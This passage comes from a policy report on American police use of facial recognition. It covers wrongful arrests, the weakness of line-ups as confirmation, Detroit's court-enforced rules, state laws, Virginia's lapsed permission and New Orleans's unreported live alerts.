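The best evidence comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Its reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which a search led to an arrest. Seventeen of those 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence against them, mostly in breach of their own policies. One police report called an unchecked result a "100% match".

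The rate of 15 out of 23, about 65 percent, can't be applied to American police in general because it covers only departments that kept detailed records and released them, which may have been more careful than average. It also counts departments rather than arrests, so a department with one lapse counts the same as one that never checks. Even if the other 52 departments all followed the rule, 20 percent of the 75 would have broken it.

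An arrest without other evidence can still catch the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests. One suspect pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending when the investigation came out. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, saying officers must be free to use "common sense".

### How many people police have wrongly arrested

The Washington Post counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. Yu and Wessler's April 2026 list of fourteen includes seven of them. It leaves out Jason Vernau of Miami, probably because the software identified him correctly. He was the man in the bank's security footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque.

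The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 by June. That autumn, news reports described two men who are not on the April list. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a father in Jacksonville, Florida, identified as "Nick". Adding these two men and Vernau to the April list makes 17 people, or 18 if the ACLU's fifteenth is none of these three.

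The real number is almost certainly higher, because cases take years to surface. Yu and Wessler list seven people the newspaper had not counted, and police had arrested four of them before its count appeared. One was Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months of 2021 in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. People also can't report a search they never hear about, and the newspaper found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure.

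Police and the people they arrest sometimes disagree about whether facial recognition was used at all. Detroit police arrested LaDonna Crutchfield in January 2024 over a shooting and released her within hours. Her lawyer obtained a heavily redacted police report that mentions a "database search" matching her to the suspect. In Michigan Public's *Lawsuit alleges incorrect facial recognition led to woman’s arrest in Detroit* (2025), an assistant chief said officers had found her through a partial licence plate and had not used facial recognition.

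Several departments made these arrests despite a written lead-only rule. The St. Louis policy calls search results "nonscientific" and says officers should not base a decision on them alone. Florence had a lead-only policy, according to Osorio's lawsuit. Miami adopted its rules years before officers arrested Vernau in 2024. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that officers in most of the known cases had received a lead-only warning and arrested an innocent person anyway.

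Detroit police made wrongful arrests after the city adopted a facial recognition policy. The city had no policy when police ran the search that led them to Robert Williams, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, but its police board approved one in 2019, before officers arrested him in January 2020. The policy had been in place for more than three years when police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023.

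### Porcha Woodruff and Angela Lipps

Detroit police investigating a January 2023 robbery and carjacking had a picture of a woman from a business's security camera. She was looking to one side, and a hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Police searched a state database of arrest photographs, which had held more than five million pictures several years earlier. The search returned 73 candidates, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff's later lawsuit. Police settled on a 2019 photograph of Woodruff.

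The detective put Woodruff's picture in a line-up with five others, and the victim chose it. The detective then applied for an arrest warrant with no other evidence. Woodruff was 32 and eight months pregnant when officers arrested her. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) points out that the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. According to the brief, the detective saw the mistake as soon as she met Woodruff in custody.

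Police held Woodruff for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Prosecutors dropped the charges about a month later, but they said they did so because the victim had not come to court, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The detective could have avoided the arrest by asking the victim whether the carjacker was pregnant.

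Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, lost far more time. A woman had used a fake identity card in thefts from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photo through facial recognition software, which returned a photograph of Lipps from social media. A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, then requested a warrant for her arrest. This account comes from the lawsuit Lipps filed in September 2026, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

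US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She had never been to North Dakota, and her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the banks' footage. She spent months in a Tennessee jail, partly because of alleged probation violations in an older case, before officers took her to North Dakota. A court there set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and she was released on Christmas Eve, after losing her home and car.

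Lipps accuses Fargo's police of failing to train and supervise officers who use facial recognition results. One department ran the search and another sought the arrest, so a rule that binds only the department with the software might not have covered the detective who sought the arrest. In Kimberlee Williams's case, someone on an email list of police and private investigators ran the search, and two of the three Maryland police forces received only a message that somebody had "recognized" her.

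### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a match

The detective in Woodruff's case could argue that she followed the lead-only rule, since she had a witness as well as a match. But the witness may have identified Woodruff only because of the same resemblance that produced the software match.

The other faces in the line-up make this worse. An officer usually picks these "fillers" by hand from a small collection, while the software has searched millions of pictures. Kovera, an expert witness for Robert Williams, concluded that Williams very probably looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. In all three known Detroit cases, the culprit was absent from the line-up and the witness chose the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the fourteen wrongful arrests they discuss to line-ups of this kind.

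A line-up is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through facial recognition, because the witness may pick an innocent lookalike. Suppose police search five million photographs, and a stranger's face clears the match threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. Each search would then return about 50 innocent people, so police would have lookalikes to choose from even if the culprit were not in the database.

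Next, suppose that when the culprit is in the database, the examiner names the culprit half the time, an innocent person a quarter of the time and nobody the rest of the time. When the culprit isn't in the database, the examiner names an innocent person half the time. These guesses are not especially harsh, because research cited in the ACLU's brief found that people choosing from candidate lists made mistakes about half the time.

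Finally, a witness looks at a line-up. Suppose the witness picks a guilty suspect 80 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time. The witness might pick an innocent suspect only 4 percent of the time if police had found that person some other way and the person looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did. The table gives the results for 1,000 searches.

| Chance that the culprit is in the database | Leads naming the culprit | Leads naming an innocent person | Witness picks the culprit | Witness picks an innocent lookalike | Innocent share of those the witness picks | Same share if innocent suspects were not lookalikes |
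|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 275 | 360 | 110 | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 250 | 375 | 200 | 150 | 43% | 7% |
| 10% | 50 | 475 | 40 | 190 | 83% | 32% |

If there is a 50 percent chance that the culprit is in the database, 43 percent of the people whom both the software and the witness pick are innocent. In an ordinary line-up under these assumptions, a witness is 20 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. When the innocent suspect is a lookalike, the witness is only twice as likely to pick the guilty one. A detective who treats the two kinds of line-up as equally strong evidence will greatly overestimate the strength of the case.

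The chance that the culprit is in the database matters just as much, and police usually don't know it. Detroit police searched arrest photographs for the carjacker without knowing whether she had ever been arrested in Michigan. If she hadn't been, every name on the list the examiner reviewed was wrong.

A stricter threshold would return fewer strangers, but it would also miss more culprits. If strangers passed it once in every 50 million comparisons, about nine in ten searches of the same database would return no strangers.

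Better line-up procedure helps less, because an officer who gives no hints can still show the witness a lookalike. In a double-blind line-up, the officer in charge doesn't know which picture shows the suspect and so can't steer the witness. That might have helped Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis. The victim had a brain injury, remembered almost nothing and first put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the remaining men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail. A judge later excluded the identification.

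An officer's own comparison of the two pictures isn't independent evidence either, though it was the only confirmation police had in Kimberlee Williams's case. Police must also take account of evidence that points away from the suspect. Police sought a warrant for Robert Dillon over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, about five hours from his home in Fort Myers. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the detective did not tell the judge that licence-plate readers had not detected Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident.

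### Detroit's stricter rules

In response to Woodruff's lawsuit, Detroit's police chief, James White, said in August 2023 that officers would no longer put pictures from facial recognition searches in photo line-ups, and that two captains would review arrest warrants in cases that used the technology. The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 made similar rules enforceable in court.

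The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the settlement. Police must have independent evidence, checked by a supervisor, before they hold a photo line-up. They may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up identification. The witness must also have seen the culprit in person. In Williams's case, police had asked a shop employee who had only watched the security video to identify the culprit.

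Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and two commanding officers must give written approval for any arrest that follows. Detectives requesting a warrant must attach a report that lists the picture's defects and gives the date of the matching photograph. A judge reading such a report would have learned that Woodruff's photograph was about four years old and that a hat hid part of the carjacker's face.

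Violations count as major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal. The department must report its searches to a civilian police board every week. Until June 2028, either side can ask the federal court to enforce the settlement, and the department can't propose changes that weaken the new protections.

Searches have fallen sharply. The department used the technology to investigate 333 violent crimes between October 2020 and December 10, 2023, or about 100 a year. The yearly figures below come from BridgeDetroit and the department's own reports.

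| Period | Searches | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 100 | Chief announces limits on line-ups in August |
| 2024 | 28 | Settlement takes effect in June |
| 2025 | 9 | None |
| January 1 to March 29, 2026 | 1 | None |

The department credits the fall in searches to the policy changes it put in place in August 2024, but the fall seems to have begun earlier. At the 2023 rate, police would have run about 50 searches by the end of June 2024, but they ran only 28 in the whole year. White's earlier announcement probably contributed, and the publicity and lawsuits may have too. The settlement may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards, because it made the rules hard for a later chief to relax.

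Detectives now have less to gain from a facial recognition search. Previously, they could put the person a search named in a line-up the next day. Now they must first find other evidence, of a kind that could have solved the case without the search, and then get several signatures.

It is less clear whether police follow the rules in the few cases where they still search. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches that violated policy that year through December 21, and the 2026 report records none in the first quarter. Police compile these figures themselves, and the figures count improper searches, not improper line-ups or arrests, which harmed Woodruff and Williams.

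It is also unclear whether wrongful arrests in Detroit have stopped. Yu and Wessler list none in the city after Woodruff's, but Detroit had only three known cases in about six years of use, or one every two years, so a gap of this length could be due to chance.

An audit could provide better evidence. The settlement required the department to examine every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, identify those without independent evidence and notify prosecutors. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not immediately supply a summary of the findings. BridgeDetroit also asked the Michigan State Police how often Detroit had requested searches from them since 2020, and was told the records would cost about $1,000. Detroit's police say they include those searches in their reports to the board.

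### State laws and New York City

Indiana has written Detroit's central idea into state law. Since July 2025, Indiana police who identify a suspect with facial recognition may not hold a line-up unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime, according to the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). The same act requires police to fill the line-up with people who resemble the suspect and to record how confident the witness was, as the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* explains.

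Indiana's line-up clause doesn't cover a detective who skips the line-up and compares the pictures personally, as police did in Kimberlee Williams's case. It also doesn't require police to report searches, so a violation is most likely to come out when a defence lawyer challenges the identification. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2025) reported that the committee version of the bill let judges suppress an identification if police broke the line-up procedure. That would give detectives a strong reason to comply, but only if the defence learns about the search.

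Massachusetts and Maine control the search itself. In Massachusetts, police need a court order for most searches and must send their requests through the state police, the motor vehicle registry or the FBI. They must also document every search for the state's public safety office, which has to publish yearly totals. Maine allows searches only for serious crimes, and only with probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the picture committed one. Maine's law keeps the results of illegal searches out of court and lets people sue to stop violations.

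Washington State requires agencies to publish an accountability report before they use facial recognition. Like Maryland, it also requires disclosure of that use to defendants. Both states forbid police from relying on a match alone for probable cause, which gives the lead-only rule the force of law. But this ban doesn't settle what the additional evidence must be. The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to say in their policy that a line-up held after a facial recognition search doesn't count as independent evidence.

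The existence of these requirements doesn't show that police obey them. Compliance should be easier to check in Massachusetts and Maine, where another agency handles many of the requests and can keep its own records. In Washington and Maryland, outsiders depend more on what police and prosecutors disclose. The known wrongful arrests based on information from Maryland police date from 2021 and 2022, before the state's 2024 law passed, so they don't show that the law has failed. To show that any of these four laws changed police conduct, researchers would need figures from before and after it took effect, like those Detroit has.

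New York City relies more on disclosure. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool, but it doesn't limit how often they search or what they do with a match. The city's inspector general for the police audits compliance and can recommend changes but can't discipline officers. The department's policy treats a match only as a lead. In April 2025 its officers nonetheless arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

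### Penalties from the courts

Judges can impose consequences even where a police policy has none. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, the Florence detective who had sought his arrest. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

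Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case is not over. But if other judges agree with Meredith, a detective who ignores the lead-only rule could face a lawsuit as well as a reprimand.

In Ohio, a trial judge threw out what police said was a murder weapon because police had not told the judge who issued the search warrant that they had used facial recognition. Prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Excluding evidence can prevent a conviction, which may matter more to a detective than a written warning. It does less for people like Woodruff, whose cases are dropped before trial.

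Settlements have had mixed effects. Detroit and Woodbridge, New Jersey, each paid $300,000 to a man its own police had wrongly arrested. Woodbridge admitted no wrongdoing. Detroit also agreed to new rules and continuing court supervision.

### Which rules changed police conduct

Detroit's 2019 policy already limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. It allowed police to treat a match only as a lead, required a supervisor to approve each match, and provided for weekly reports and possible dismissal for violations. Under that policy, police ran about 100 searches a year and arrested Woodruff on the basis of a match and a line-up. The reports and the threat of dismissal were not enough to prevent that arrest, at least while the policy let detectives treat a line-up as independent evidence.

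The later rules closed that gap and required senior officers to approve each arrest. These changes have the best evidence behind them, though it comes only from Detroit and shows a fall in searches rather than in wrongful arrests. Detroit was also under unusual pressure from three lawsuits and national attention, so the same rules might do less in another department.

Indiana could provide a cleaner test of whether the line-up rule works on its own. Police across the state must now follow a rule similar to Detroit's, but without Detroit's weekly reports, extra signatures or federal court order. Courts or researchers could test its effect by counting the line-ups that followed facial recognition searches before and after July 2025.

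## Virginia and New Orleans after their bans were replaced by rules

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and replaced the ban with rules a year later. New Orleans adopted its ban in December 2020 and replaced it with rules in July 2022. Hardly any Virginia police department used the technology in the two years after the change, but New Orleans officers received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years without telling the city council. Virginia's rules expired on July 1, 2026, and the state's published code shows the 2021 ban in force again.

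### Virginia's one-year ban

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc* (2021) forbade local law-enforcement agencies and campus police to "purchase or deploy" facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it. Agencies already using the technology had to stop by July 1, 2021. The bill's chief sponsor was Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate, according to VPAP (2021). Lawmakers approved it unanimously, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*. John Jones, who ran the state sheriffs' association, objected that the bill froze police use and said earlier versions would have let each locality decide.

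Virginia's ban was narrower than San Francisco's. It didn't mention information obtained from facial recognition, so a detective who asked another agency to run a search could argue that they had not purchased or deployed anything. Insurance Journal reported that the ban also left out the State Police, whose software searched mugshots.

Lawmakers also tried to require that any later law lifting the ban give each agency exclusive control of its system and make the data accessible only with a warrant. But one legislature can't bind the next, and in 2022 lawmakers deleted those terms along with the ban. The rules they passed instead let police search without a warrant.

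The new law passed with votes from 31 Republicans and 23 Democrats in the House of Delegates, and from 11 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the Senate, including every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell the technology, said legislators had passed the original ban quickly and with little review at the height of the pandemic. Delegate Marcia Price opposed the change, citing Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit.

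### What the 2022 rules required

The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) lists 14 permitted purposes. Police could try to identify people they reasonably suspected of a crime, as well as victims, witnesses, missing people and the dead. The law did not limit searches to serious crimes, so police could use the technology to identify a suspected shoplifter. In that respect, the law was much looser than Friedman's proposal to Congress.

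The state's purchasing office had to approve the software, which needed a score of at least 98 percent "true positives" in a relevant NIST test. A true positive is a search that finds the right person when that person's photograph is in the database. The standard allowed software to miss up to two people in every hundred, but set no limit on false matches. A vendor can often raise its score by lowering the similarity threshold, which also produces more false matches.

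Software also had to show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but the law did not define "minimal". In a summary for police, the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes the standard as 98 percent across all demographic groups, but the law requires that score only in one or more datasets.

Police could not use a match to establish probable cause when requesting a search or arrest warrant, though a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. This was stricter than an ordinary lead-only rule, which lets a match count alongside other evidence. But unlike Detroit's settlement, it still allowed a detective to put the matched person in a line-up and take the witness's identification to a judge, who might never learn that software had picked the suspect.

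Virginia also prohibited police from using facial recognition to track an identified person through public places in real time. The State Police had to write a model policy that covered training and checks by a second examiner. Before using the technology, a department had to publish a policy at least as strict as that model. The department also had to give its local governing body 30 days' notice before acquiring a system, unless that body had ordered the purchase.

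Few places have required police to disclose so much about their use of facial recognition. Each April, chiefs whose departments used it had to publish the number of searches, how many produced candidates and leads, how many cases closed as a result, the types of offence, and the demographics of the people whose pictures they searched.

An operator of the software who broke the department's policy or ran a search for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanour and had to retrain. A second violation meant dismissal and a more serious misdemeanour charge. A detective who received a lead and arrested the wrong person faced no penalty under this law.

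### Two years of reports with nothing in them

The 2022 law required the state's criminal justice agency to study the departments' reports and recommend improvements by November 2025. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. It therefore made no recommendations on accuracy, training or second examiners.

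To find out why, the agency surveyed 199 local and campus police departments and received 154 usable responses. Of these departments, 151 said they had not used facial recognition, even through another agency or a company. The other three said they had. Two had not reported it because the investigations were still going on, and the third didn't know it had to.

The law did let chiefs leave out information that could compromise an investigation. But a count of searches alone would rarely do that, and without one the public record showed no use. Three departments out of 154 is still very few, but another 35 never answered, and departments with something to hide may have been less likely to do so.

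The Virginia State Police reported no facial recognition searches from 2022 to 2024. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* also reports none and says the force stopped using its software in March 2024 without replacing it. The figure for 2022 is surprising because the sponsor of the new law had pointed to State Police use as a reason to pass it. It isn't clear whether the searches had stopped by then or had always been rare.

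Sheriffs are a larger gap, because the state surveyed only police departments and in most Virginia counties the sheriff's office is the main police force. The rules on use and record-keeping applied to any "local law-enforcement agency", which probably includes sheriffs, but the duty to publish an annual report applied to "any chief of police". A sheriff could therefore argue that sheriffs had to log searches but not publish them. The State Police seem to have expected sheriffs to take part, since their model policy has a blank for the name of an "SO", presumably a sheriff's office. Nobody has published figures showing whether any sheriff used the technology.

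### Why so few departments used it

Departments could give more than one reason in the survey. The table combines the 132 departments that had never considered facial recognition with the 19 that considered it and decided against it.

| Reason | Never considered it (132) | Considered it and declined (19) | Share of all 151 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough money | 67 | 13 | 53% |
| No particular reason, never thought of it | 57 | Not asked | 38% |
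| Not enough staff | 37 | 4 | 27% |
| Not useful for the department's cases | 22 | 2 | 16% |
| Other | 11 | 4 | 10% |
| Hard to meet the reporting requirements | 5 | 0 | 3% |
| Hard to meet the model policy | 3 | 1 | 3% |

Of the 132 departments, 67 gave money as a reason, which is 51 percent. The state reported 33 percent because it divided by the total number of reasons given instead of the number of departments, and this makes money look less important than it was.

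At most nine departments, or 6 percent, blamed the rules. This probably understates the rules' effect, because training and a second examiner take money and staff time. One department called the legal requirements "a moving target" and said it would rely on traditional policing. But the rules can't have deterred the 57 departments that had never thought about facial recognition, and a ban would have made no practical difference to them either.

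Some comments suggest how use could spread. One department said it had access to facial recognition through partner agencies "if the need should arise". Another had cameras throughout the town from Verkada, a security company, but had not added facial recognition to them. This is close to Volokh's example of the cheap camera upgrade. Others gave reasons for not using facial recognition that had little to do with law, such as residents' resistance to licence plate readers.

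The review's summary also overstates how many departments had ruled the technology out. According to the summary, 132 would probably not consider it in the next two years and 26 might, but those figures add up to more than the 151 departments involved. The detailed results show that the state asked only the 132 departments that had never considered facial recognition. Of those, 106 said no and 26, or about one in five, said yes, though several of the 26 said it depended on funding.

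### The ban comes back

The last clause of the 2022 law ended the whole act on July 1, 2026, including the permission to use facial recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services mentioned this date only as the end of the reporting requirement. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council listed the act among those due to expire, and its list of new laws from the 2026 session includes no replacement.

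A copy of the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* printed in July 2026 shows the rules for campus police ending that month and the 2021 ban taking effect in their place. The contents list of the Code's *Police and Public Order* shows the same change for local police. Unlike California, which put an end date on its ban, Virginia put one on its permission, so local police use became unlawful when nobody extended that permission.

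The restored ban keeps some of its old gaps and may have a new one. The clause that made existing users stop referred to technology in use before July 2021, so a department that lawfully acquired a system under the 2022 rules might argue that continuing to use it is not a new purchase or deployment. Bristol, a small city on the Tennessee border, could test that argument because its facial recognition programme dates from 2025.

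The State Police are again without specific rules. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* marks the section covering them as effective only until July 2026, and the ban doesn't name them. Supporters of the 2022 law had wanted to close this gap. The gap matters less while the State Police have no software, but they could now buy some without meeting the 98 percent standard or publishing their searches.

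With so few users, few departments probably had a reason to ask for the rules to be renewed. The expiry also ended the duty to report, so a department that searched in early 2026 no longer has to publish a count the following April.

### How Virginia's police followed rules for a tool they did use

Virginia's experience with automatic licence plate readers gives a better idea of compliance, because many more departments use them. These cameras record each passing car's plate, with the time and place. A 2025 law required agencies to have a policy, barred them from keeping the data for more than 21 days, and restricted sharing.

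The first survey after the law took effect found widespread violations. Of the 159 agencies that responded, 26 had no policy, 33 kept data for too long, and another 20 still gave police in other states access to their data (WHRO, 2026). Dana Schrad, who heads the state's association of police chiefs, said some agencies were unsure whether their supplier, Flock Safety, had automatically switched sharing off. Those agencies were relying on the company's settings to comply with state law and had not checked them.

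Compliance then improved. Cline (2026), in *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns*, reported that a second survey found six agencies without a policy, seven keeping data too long and four continuously sharing it outside the state. The response rate rose from 70 percent to nearly all agencies with readers, so nonresponse by violators probably does not explain the improvement. But agencies were still self-reporting, and staff of the Virginia State Crime Commission, which ran the survey, could not determine whether the agencies fully complied. Agencies reported about 20 incidents of unauthorized use, and only two criminal charges followed.

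In November 2026 the commission recommended stricter penalties for breaking the sharing rules. Officers would lose their certification, and agencies would pay $5,000 for each record shared improperly. The commission also recommended a new exception that would let police share data with federal and out-of-state agencies without a court order when someone faces an imminent threat of bodily harm, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia Crime Commission backs letting police share license plate reader data* (2026).

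Senators Glen Sturtevant and Lashrecse Aird plan bills to ban license plate readers, while Senator Scott Surovell prefers tighter rules, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia lawmakers push statewide ban on license plate readers* (2026). Aird sponsored the 2021 facial recognition ban, and Surovell sponsored the rules that replaced it. Police across the state already depend on the readers, but Cline reported that seventeen localities are reconsidering or scaling back theirs.

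### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans police hid their use of facial recognition before the city banned it. Officials denied for years that police used it. In late 2020 the department admitted that officers had been getting searches through state and federal partners, and the city council banned the technology that December.

Under the rules that replaced the ban in July 2022, police investigating a violent crime had to send a still picture to trained examiners at a state facility. Police could not use the technology for general surveillance and had to report their searches to the council.

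The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that officers had also been using live facial recognition. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, runs a private camera network in the city, and more than 200 of its cameras could recognize faces. When the software found a possible match, it sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. These alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests from 2023 to April 2025. The police did not mention any of these arrests in their required reports to the council.

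The main safeguards in the 2022 rules depended on an officer requesting a search. The officer had to have a violent crime to investigate and a picture to submit, and a state examiner then reviewed the result. With live alerts, the software searched the face of everyone who walked past before any officer was involved, and the state examiners had no part in the process. Project NOLA also had no formal contract with the city, so there was no purchase for the council to question.

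The number of arrests shows that the alerts helped police find people, but not how often the software was wrong. Estimating that would require knowing how many alerts officers received and how many people they stopped and released. Some of the arrests were for nonviolent offences, for which the council had not permitted even an ordinary facial recognition search.

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, stopped the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were lawful. Her order applied only to her own officers, and the network could keep running because the cameras belonged to other people. Later that year the council considered an ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition and legalized much of what police had been doing, but its sponsors withdrew it.

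A ban might not have prevented any of this. Project NOLA could have built the same network, and the police had already shown that they would use other people's systems without telling the public. But a ban would have left less room for dispute over whether the alerts were allowed. Once some uses were lawful, an officer could assume that somebody had approved the alerts, and Kirkpatrick needed a review to decide whether the alerts met the rules.

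### Why the two places differed

New Orleans police had a stronger reason to want facial recognition than most departments in Virginia. The city had a high murder rate, while many Virginia departments serve small towns. One small-town department told the state that nearly everyone in its area travels by car and that its licence plate readers worked well. But Virginia also has cities with serious violent crime, and differences in need can't explain why a large department in one of them would do without the technology. The state's review doesn't report those cities' answers separately.

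Money probably mattered more. More than half of the Virginia departments that didn't use facial recognition said they couldn't afford it. In New Orleans, a nonprofit bought and managed many of the cameras, so the police could get alerts without having to budget for them. Milwaukee's police nearly made a similar deal with Biometrica. If use was low in Virginia mainly because of the price, it could rise quickly once a supplier gave the software away or a camera company included it in a standard package.

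Spending rules also do little when police accept alerts from a private supplier's equipment. Virginia required notice to local officials before a department procured a system, and many surveillance oversight ordinances require approval for a purchase or contract. However, Virginia's rules also defined facial recognition as a "system or service" and forbade real-time tracking of an identified person, so they would probably have prohibited alerts like Project NOLA's. New Orleans officers used those alerts despite a comparable prohibition.

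Neither place had anyone outside the police routinely checking the reports. Virginia learned of the three unreported users only because they answered a state survey honestly. In New Orleans, reporters compared the police department's reports with arrest records and Project NOLA's posts about its successes. The council could have done the same, since the nonprofit's posts were public. It could also have required any supplier of facial recognition results to send its log directly to the council, which would have exposed the missing arrests.

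## Whether rules entrench the technology

Virginia let local police use facial recognition under rules for four years, and then the permission expired, apparently without opposition. In New Orleans, officers went far beyond what the rules allowed. Both cases fit Selinger and Hartzog's slippery slope argument, since a supporter can say that New Orleans was already sliding and Virginia had not started yet. An argument that fits every outcome is hard to learn from, so it helps to say in advance what would count as evidence for and against entrenchment.

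### What entrenchment predicts

| Prediction about places that adopt rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Use grows faster than where governments banned the technology or never regulated it | Searches stay flat or fall, or grow just as fast without rules |
| The list of permitted purposes gets longer | Legislators leave the list alone or shorten it |
| Safeguards weaken | Legislators, courts or police tighten them |
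| Governments remove the technology less often than elsewhere | They remove it about as often |

Growth in police use is weak evidence that rules entrench facial recognition, because the software became more accurate everywhere after 2019 and police use a tool more when it works better. Entrenchment also requires that a government struggle to remove the tool even after it comes to think allowing it was a mistake.

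The American cases fit these predictions badly. Hardly any Virginia departments reported using the technology. Detroit's searches fell from about 100 a year to nine while its rules got stricter. In New Orleans, use spread from photographs to live scanning, but the rules had not authorized live scanning, and sponsors withdrew the ordinance that would have allowed it. The third prediction seems to fit San Francisco, which weakened its approval procedure for other surveillance tools in 2024, but that city has a ban on facial recognition.

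### Four ways a permitted tool could become hard to remove

Police departments that adopt facial recognition spend money on software, training, contracts and cameras. They can't recover that money by stopping, but stopping makes the waste visible, and a contract may carry a penalty for leaving early. If sunk costs entrench facial recognition, we would expect officials to cite past spending when they vote to continue, and departments that spent more to keep it longer than departments that got similar results for less. Detroit had spent almost $2.4 million by 2022 and still has the software, but the spending did not keep detectives using it. Sunk costs also build up in departments with no rules, so they are a reason to keep the technology out, not a reason to think that regulating existing use makes things worse.

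Approval may also lend a tool legitimacy it has not earned. The best-developed theory of this comes from employment law. *Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how American employers responded to vague civil rights statutes by creating anti-discrimination policies, compliance offices and grievance procedures. Some of these measures protected workers, but others did little. Judges nonetheless came to treat the existence of such measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Through this process, which Edelman called symbolic compliance, employers ended up shaping what counted as obeying the laws meant to restrain them.

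Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies produce privacy policies, impact assessments and training records, and these documents can take the place of protecting privacy. Police use of facial recognition produces similar documents, and Detroit had many of them when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff.

Legitimacy entrenches a technology only if having a policy makes officials, judges or voters less willing to remove the tool than they would be if they looked only at how police used it. An ineffective policy is not enough to show this, though, and Detroit's experience suggests the opposite. Lawsuits there exposed the gap between the policy and the practice, and the city ended up with rules that a federal court can enforce.

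Police may lobby to keep a tool they already use. Once detectives depend on it, their chiefs and unions have examples to show legislators, while the people who would benefit from removing it are scattered and mostly don't know that police searched for them. Evidence of this would be a police force that was indifferent to the tool before adopting it and campaigned for it afterwards. Lobbying by vendors is weaker evidence, because they also lobby against bans. Reuters partly credited vendors for the 2022 repeals.

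Courts can also come to treat permitted use as normal, and supporters of a ban fear this will happen under the Fourth Amendment. Rulings that cite common or approved use as a reason to allow more of it would be evidence of this. At least one prominent American ruling has gone the other way so far, when a Kentucky judge refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over an arrest based on an uncorroborated match. Britain has gone further with live scanning than any American city, and its courts have ruled on it more directly.

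### Britain expanded first and is legislating second

Police in London and south Wales began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and 2017. No act of Parliament mentioned the technology. Officers relied on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

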